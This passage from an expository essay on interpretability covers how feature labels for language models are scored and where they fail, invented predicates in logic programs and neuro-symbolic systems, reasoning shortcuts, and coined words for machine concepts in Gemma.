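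A cheaper test, known as fuzzing, shows a model some text with certain tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features and their labels. The directory cuts its positive examples to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so that point is usually the ninth token. For 500 random features, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the label, got an accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did read the labels got 0.838. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the directory's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and depends less on that reconstruction, still got 0.969.)

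The models were not necessarily exploiting the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The labels do carry information, but much less than a score of 0.838 suggests. On ordinary text without the giveaway, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the real labels and 0.013 from shuffled ones.

A label can also be right about the examples it came from and wrong elsewhere. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". At a late layer of the model Gemma-3-27B, these features failed to respond to reworded English sentences 7.3% of the time, and to the same sentences in Serbian 30.1% of the time. Serbian has two alphabets, and the failure rate was 25.6% in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic,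 though the words were identical. The "Olympic athletes" feature missed a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was written in Cyrillic. Part of the gap between English and Serbian arises because Karne chose features that had already responded to the English originals, but this can't explain the difference between the alphabets.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, try to improve feature labels by experiment. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the network, and revises the label. The agent corrected one label from knowledge of technology and troubleshooting to informal French in discussions of those topics. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fitted about equally well,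 so the agent reported that no single label was adequate.

A revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each feature got up to four revised labels and only one original. A random ranking of four revised labels and one original would put a revised label first 80% of the time.

Many labels never get this much attention. *Follow the Features* (2026), which presents a method for choosing training data, reports that only one of the four features the method picked out as most important had both a public description and the activation records needed to check it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats such labels as brief aids to the reader, "not as definitive names for model circuits". Anthropic has trained its model Claude to turn its internal states into text directly, though Karne warns that these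 descriptions could also fail without being noticed on unfamiliar inputs.

### The same test for an invented predicate

The prediction test works better on an invented predicate because one can often check every case instead of a sample. For example, the recursive inv is true of eight of the 25 ordered pairs in the family of Henry, Jane, John, Alice and Rose. Each row below compares those eight pairs with the pairs a proposed name would predict. The last column is the F-measure, which Sato and colleagues used for their abduced relations.

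| Proposed name | Pairs it predicts | Of these, inv is true of | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| relative from an earlier generation | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| male ancestor | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| parent | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| relative | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The second name is wrong only about Alice and Rose, since Alice is Rose's aunt. A test modeled on the neural procedure would use five pairs for which inv is true and five random pairs for which it is false. Since there are 17 false pairs, the sample would leave out Alice and Rose 71% of the time, and the wrong name would then get a perfect score. Checking all 25 pairs avoids this.

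Even a full check of one family can't distinguish "ancestor" from "ancestor at most three generations back", because both score 1.00. Researchers can either find a larger family or read the recursive clause, which sets no limit on the number of generations. People who label neural features have no equivalent clause to read.

High scores can hide systematic errors here too. The poker predicate has_consecutive_ranks accepts nine of the ten runs that players call consecutive, missing only the run from 10 to ace. Each run covers the same number of hands, so the name has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.95, but it is wrong for every hand with the highest straight.

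The test also needs a person or labelled data to establish which cases a name covers, so it can only check a name whose meaning is already settled. For "ancestor", the cases are easy to establish when parent facts are available.

### Rules on top of a network

The comparison so far assumes that people recorded the basic facts. In many newer systems, the rules are symbolic, but a neural network determines from an image whether a basic predicate such as color(O,blue) holds.

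NeSy-π, the system that Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, describe, invents predicates on top of such a network. It starts with basic predicates for an object's shape, its colour, its presence in an image, and the distance and direction between two objects. It then builds candidate clauses and gives each set of clauses two scores between 0 and 1. *Necessity* is the average probability that the clauses assign to the positive images. *Sufficiency* is the average, over the negative images, of 1 minus that probability. NeSy-π turns the sets that do best on either score into new predicates, which later clauses can use. For example:

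```
inv_pred3(X) :- in(A,X), color(A,blue), in(B,X), color(B,blue).
inv_pred3(X) :- in(A,X), color(A,red), in(B,X), color(B,red).
```

Sha and colleagues read this as "There is a pair of objects with the same color (blue or red)". That reading fits if A and B must be different objects, which the clauses don't require. The shorter name "same colour" would wrongly include a pair of green objects.

NeSy-π can also define new predicates using ones it has already invented. In one solution, inv_pred1 means that two objects share a colour, and inv_pred2 uses inv_pred1 in its definition and means that they share both colour and shape. Without invention, a person would have to write these definitions as background knowledge. The system solved most of the test patterns, and its accuracy reached 0.9 on "full house", which has 3,024 varieties. The experiments measured accuracy and speed, so the claim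 that the invented predicates are interpretable depends on the researchers' own explanations of what they mean.

These definitions can only be as meaningful as color(O,blue), and its meaning depends on how the network learned it. If people trained the network on labelled examples of blue things, the name is probably accurate. But in many systems of this kind, the network learns its concepts only from whether the final answer is right.

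### Right answers from the wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that can result, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives accurate answers that obey its rules while its concepts stand for the wrong things. In the paper's driving example, a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network is trained on dashcam images labeled only with whether the car should have stopped. It might learn to report a red light whenever either one is present, and never to report a pedestrian.

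| In the road | Intended concepts | Concepts under the shortcut | Action under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red_light | stop |
| Red light only | red_light | red_light | stop |
| Both | pedestrian, red_light | red_light | stop |

The car behaves correctly until its rules change. Suppose a new emergency rule lets it proceed if there is no pedestrian. In the second row, the network's output is "no pedestrian" even though one is present, so the car drives towards the pedestrian.

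More driving data of the same kind wouldn't help. In each of the three situations where the car must stop, the network can output a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the action will still be right. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the concepts, only one of which is intended.

In other tasks, more data does help. Marconato and colleagues also consider a network that reads pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. Suppose its training data are the pair 45, with the sum 9, and the pair 32, with the sum 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are 60 ways to read the four digits that fit both sums, because two digits can make 9 in ten ways and 5 in six ways. If each digit must be read as a different number, 36 remain. Adding the pair 43, with the sum 7, cuts the number to six, and adding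 44, with the sum 8, leaves only the correct reading.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrian and red_light. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as checking that an arbitrary logical formula can never be true. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a shortcut in logical terms as a model that satisfies every rule but isn't the intended one. The relations A and B between genres and languages had the same problem, but the concepts in these papers already have names, which are misleading when a model learns a shortcut.

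A small amount of labelling is often enough to correct the concepts a network learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports a method that uses one labelled example of each concept. On two standard tests, the method raised the accuracy (F-measure) of the concepts in DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with Prolog-style rules, from 4% to 96% and from 25% to 94%. The concepts already had names, but the network had lacked labelled examples of them.

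An invented predicate can sometimes keep its meaning despite a shortcut among its parts. If the network swaps blue and red, the two clauses of inv_pred3 change places and the predicate is still true of the same images. Similarly, inv would still mean parent if someone had swapped mother and father throughout the records. But the color swap would make a predicate for blue spheres mean red spheres, and a reader couldn't tell from its clauses.

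### New words for machine concepts

So far, every proposed name has come from existing language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that existing words aren't enough, because machines have some concepts that people lack, and they propose coining new words. OpenAI had already raised the possibility that some neurons stand for single concepts that humans have no words for.

Their best example is earlier work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. If that is right, people can learn a machine's concept that no human had named.

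Hewitt and his co-authors think new words are useful even if a description in ordinary words may always be possible, because the description would often be too cumbersome to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Invented predicates shorten rules in the same way. Hewitt and his co-authors also think, as McDermott did about G1073, that a new label guards against assuming too much. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron", but a new word would have reminded them that what it tracked might differ from human sentiment.

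One test of the idea added a new word to the language model Gemma and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the training made it more likely to give the highest-rated answers when a prompt used the new word. Gemma's answers then averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own rating when it was asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not". In one of the "extremely not" answers, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The difference in ratings is small, but it gives people some idea of what Gemma rates highly.

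In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked the model what its new words meant. They tested each description by substituting it for the word in the prompt, much like unfolding. The table shows how far each version of the prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
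|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Unfolding never changes a program's answers, but these substitutions sometimes did. The description for frequent use of "like" lost most of the effect, and the description for wrong answers had a stronger effect than the original.

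Some of the synonyms also worked only on language models. For the word that meant single-sentence answers, one of Gemma's suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different model, Gemini, also gave much shorter replies. By the prediction test, "lack" is therefore a fairly good name for brevity when the reader is a language model.
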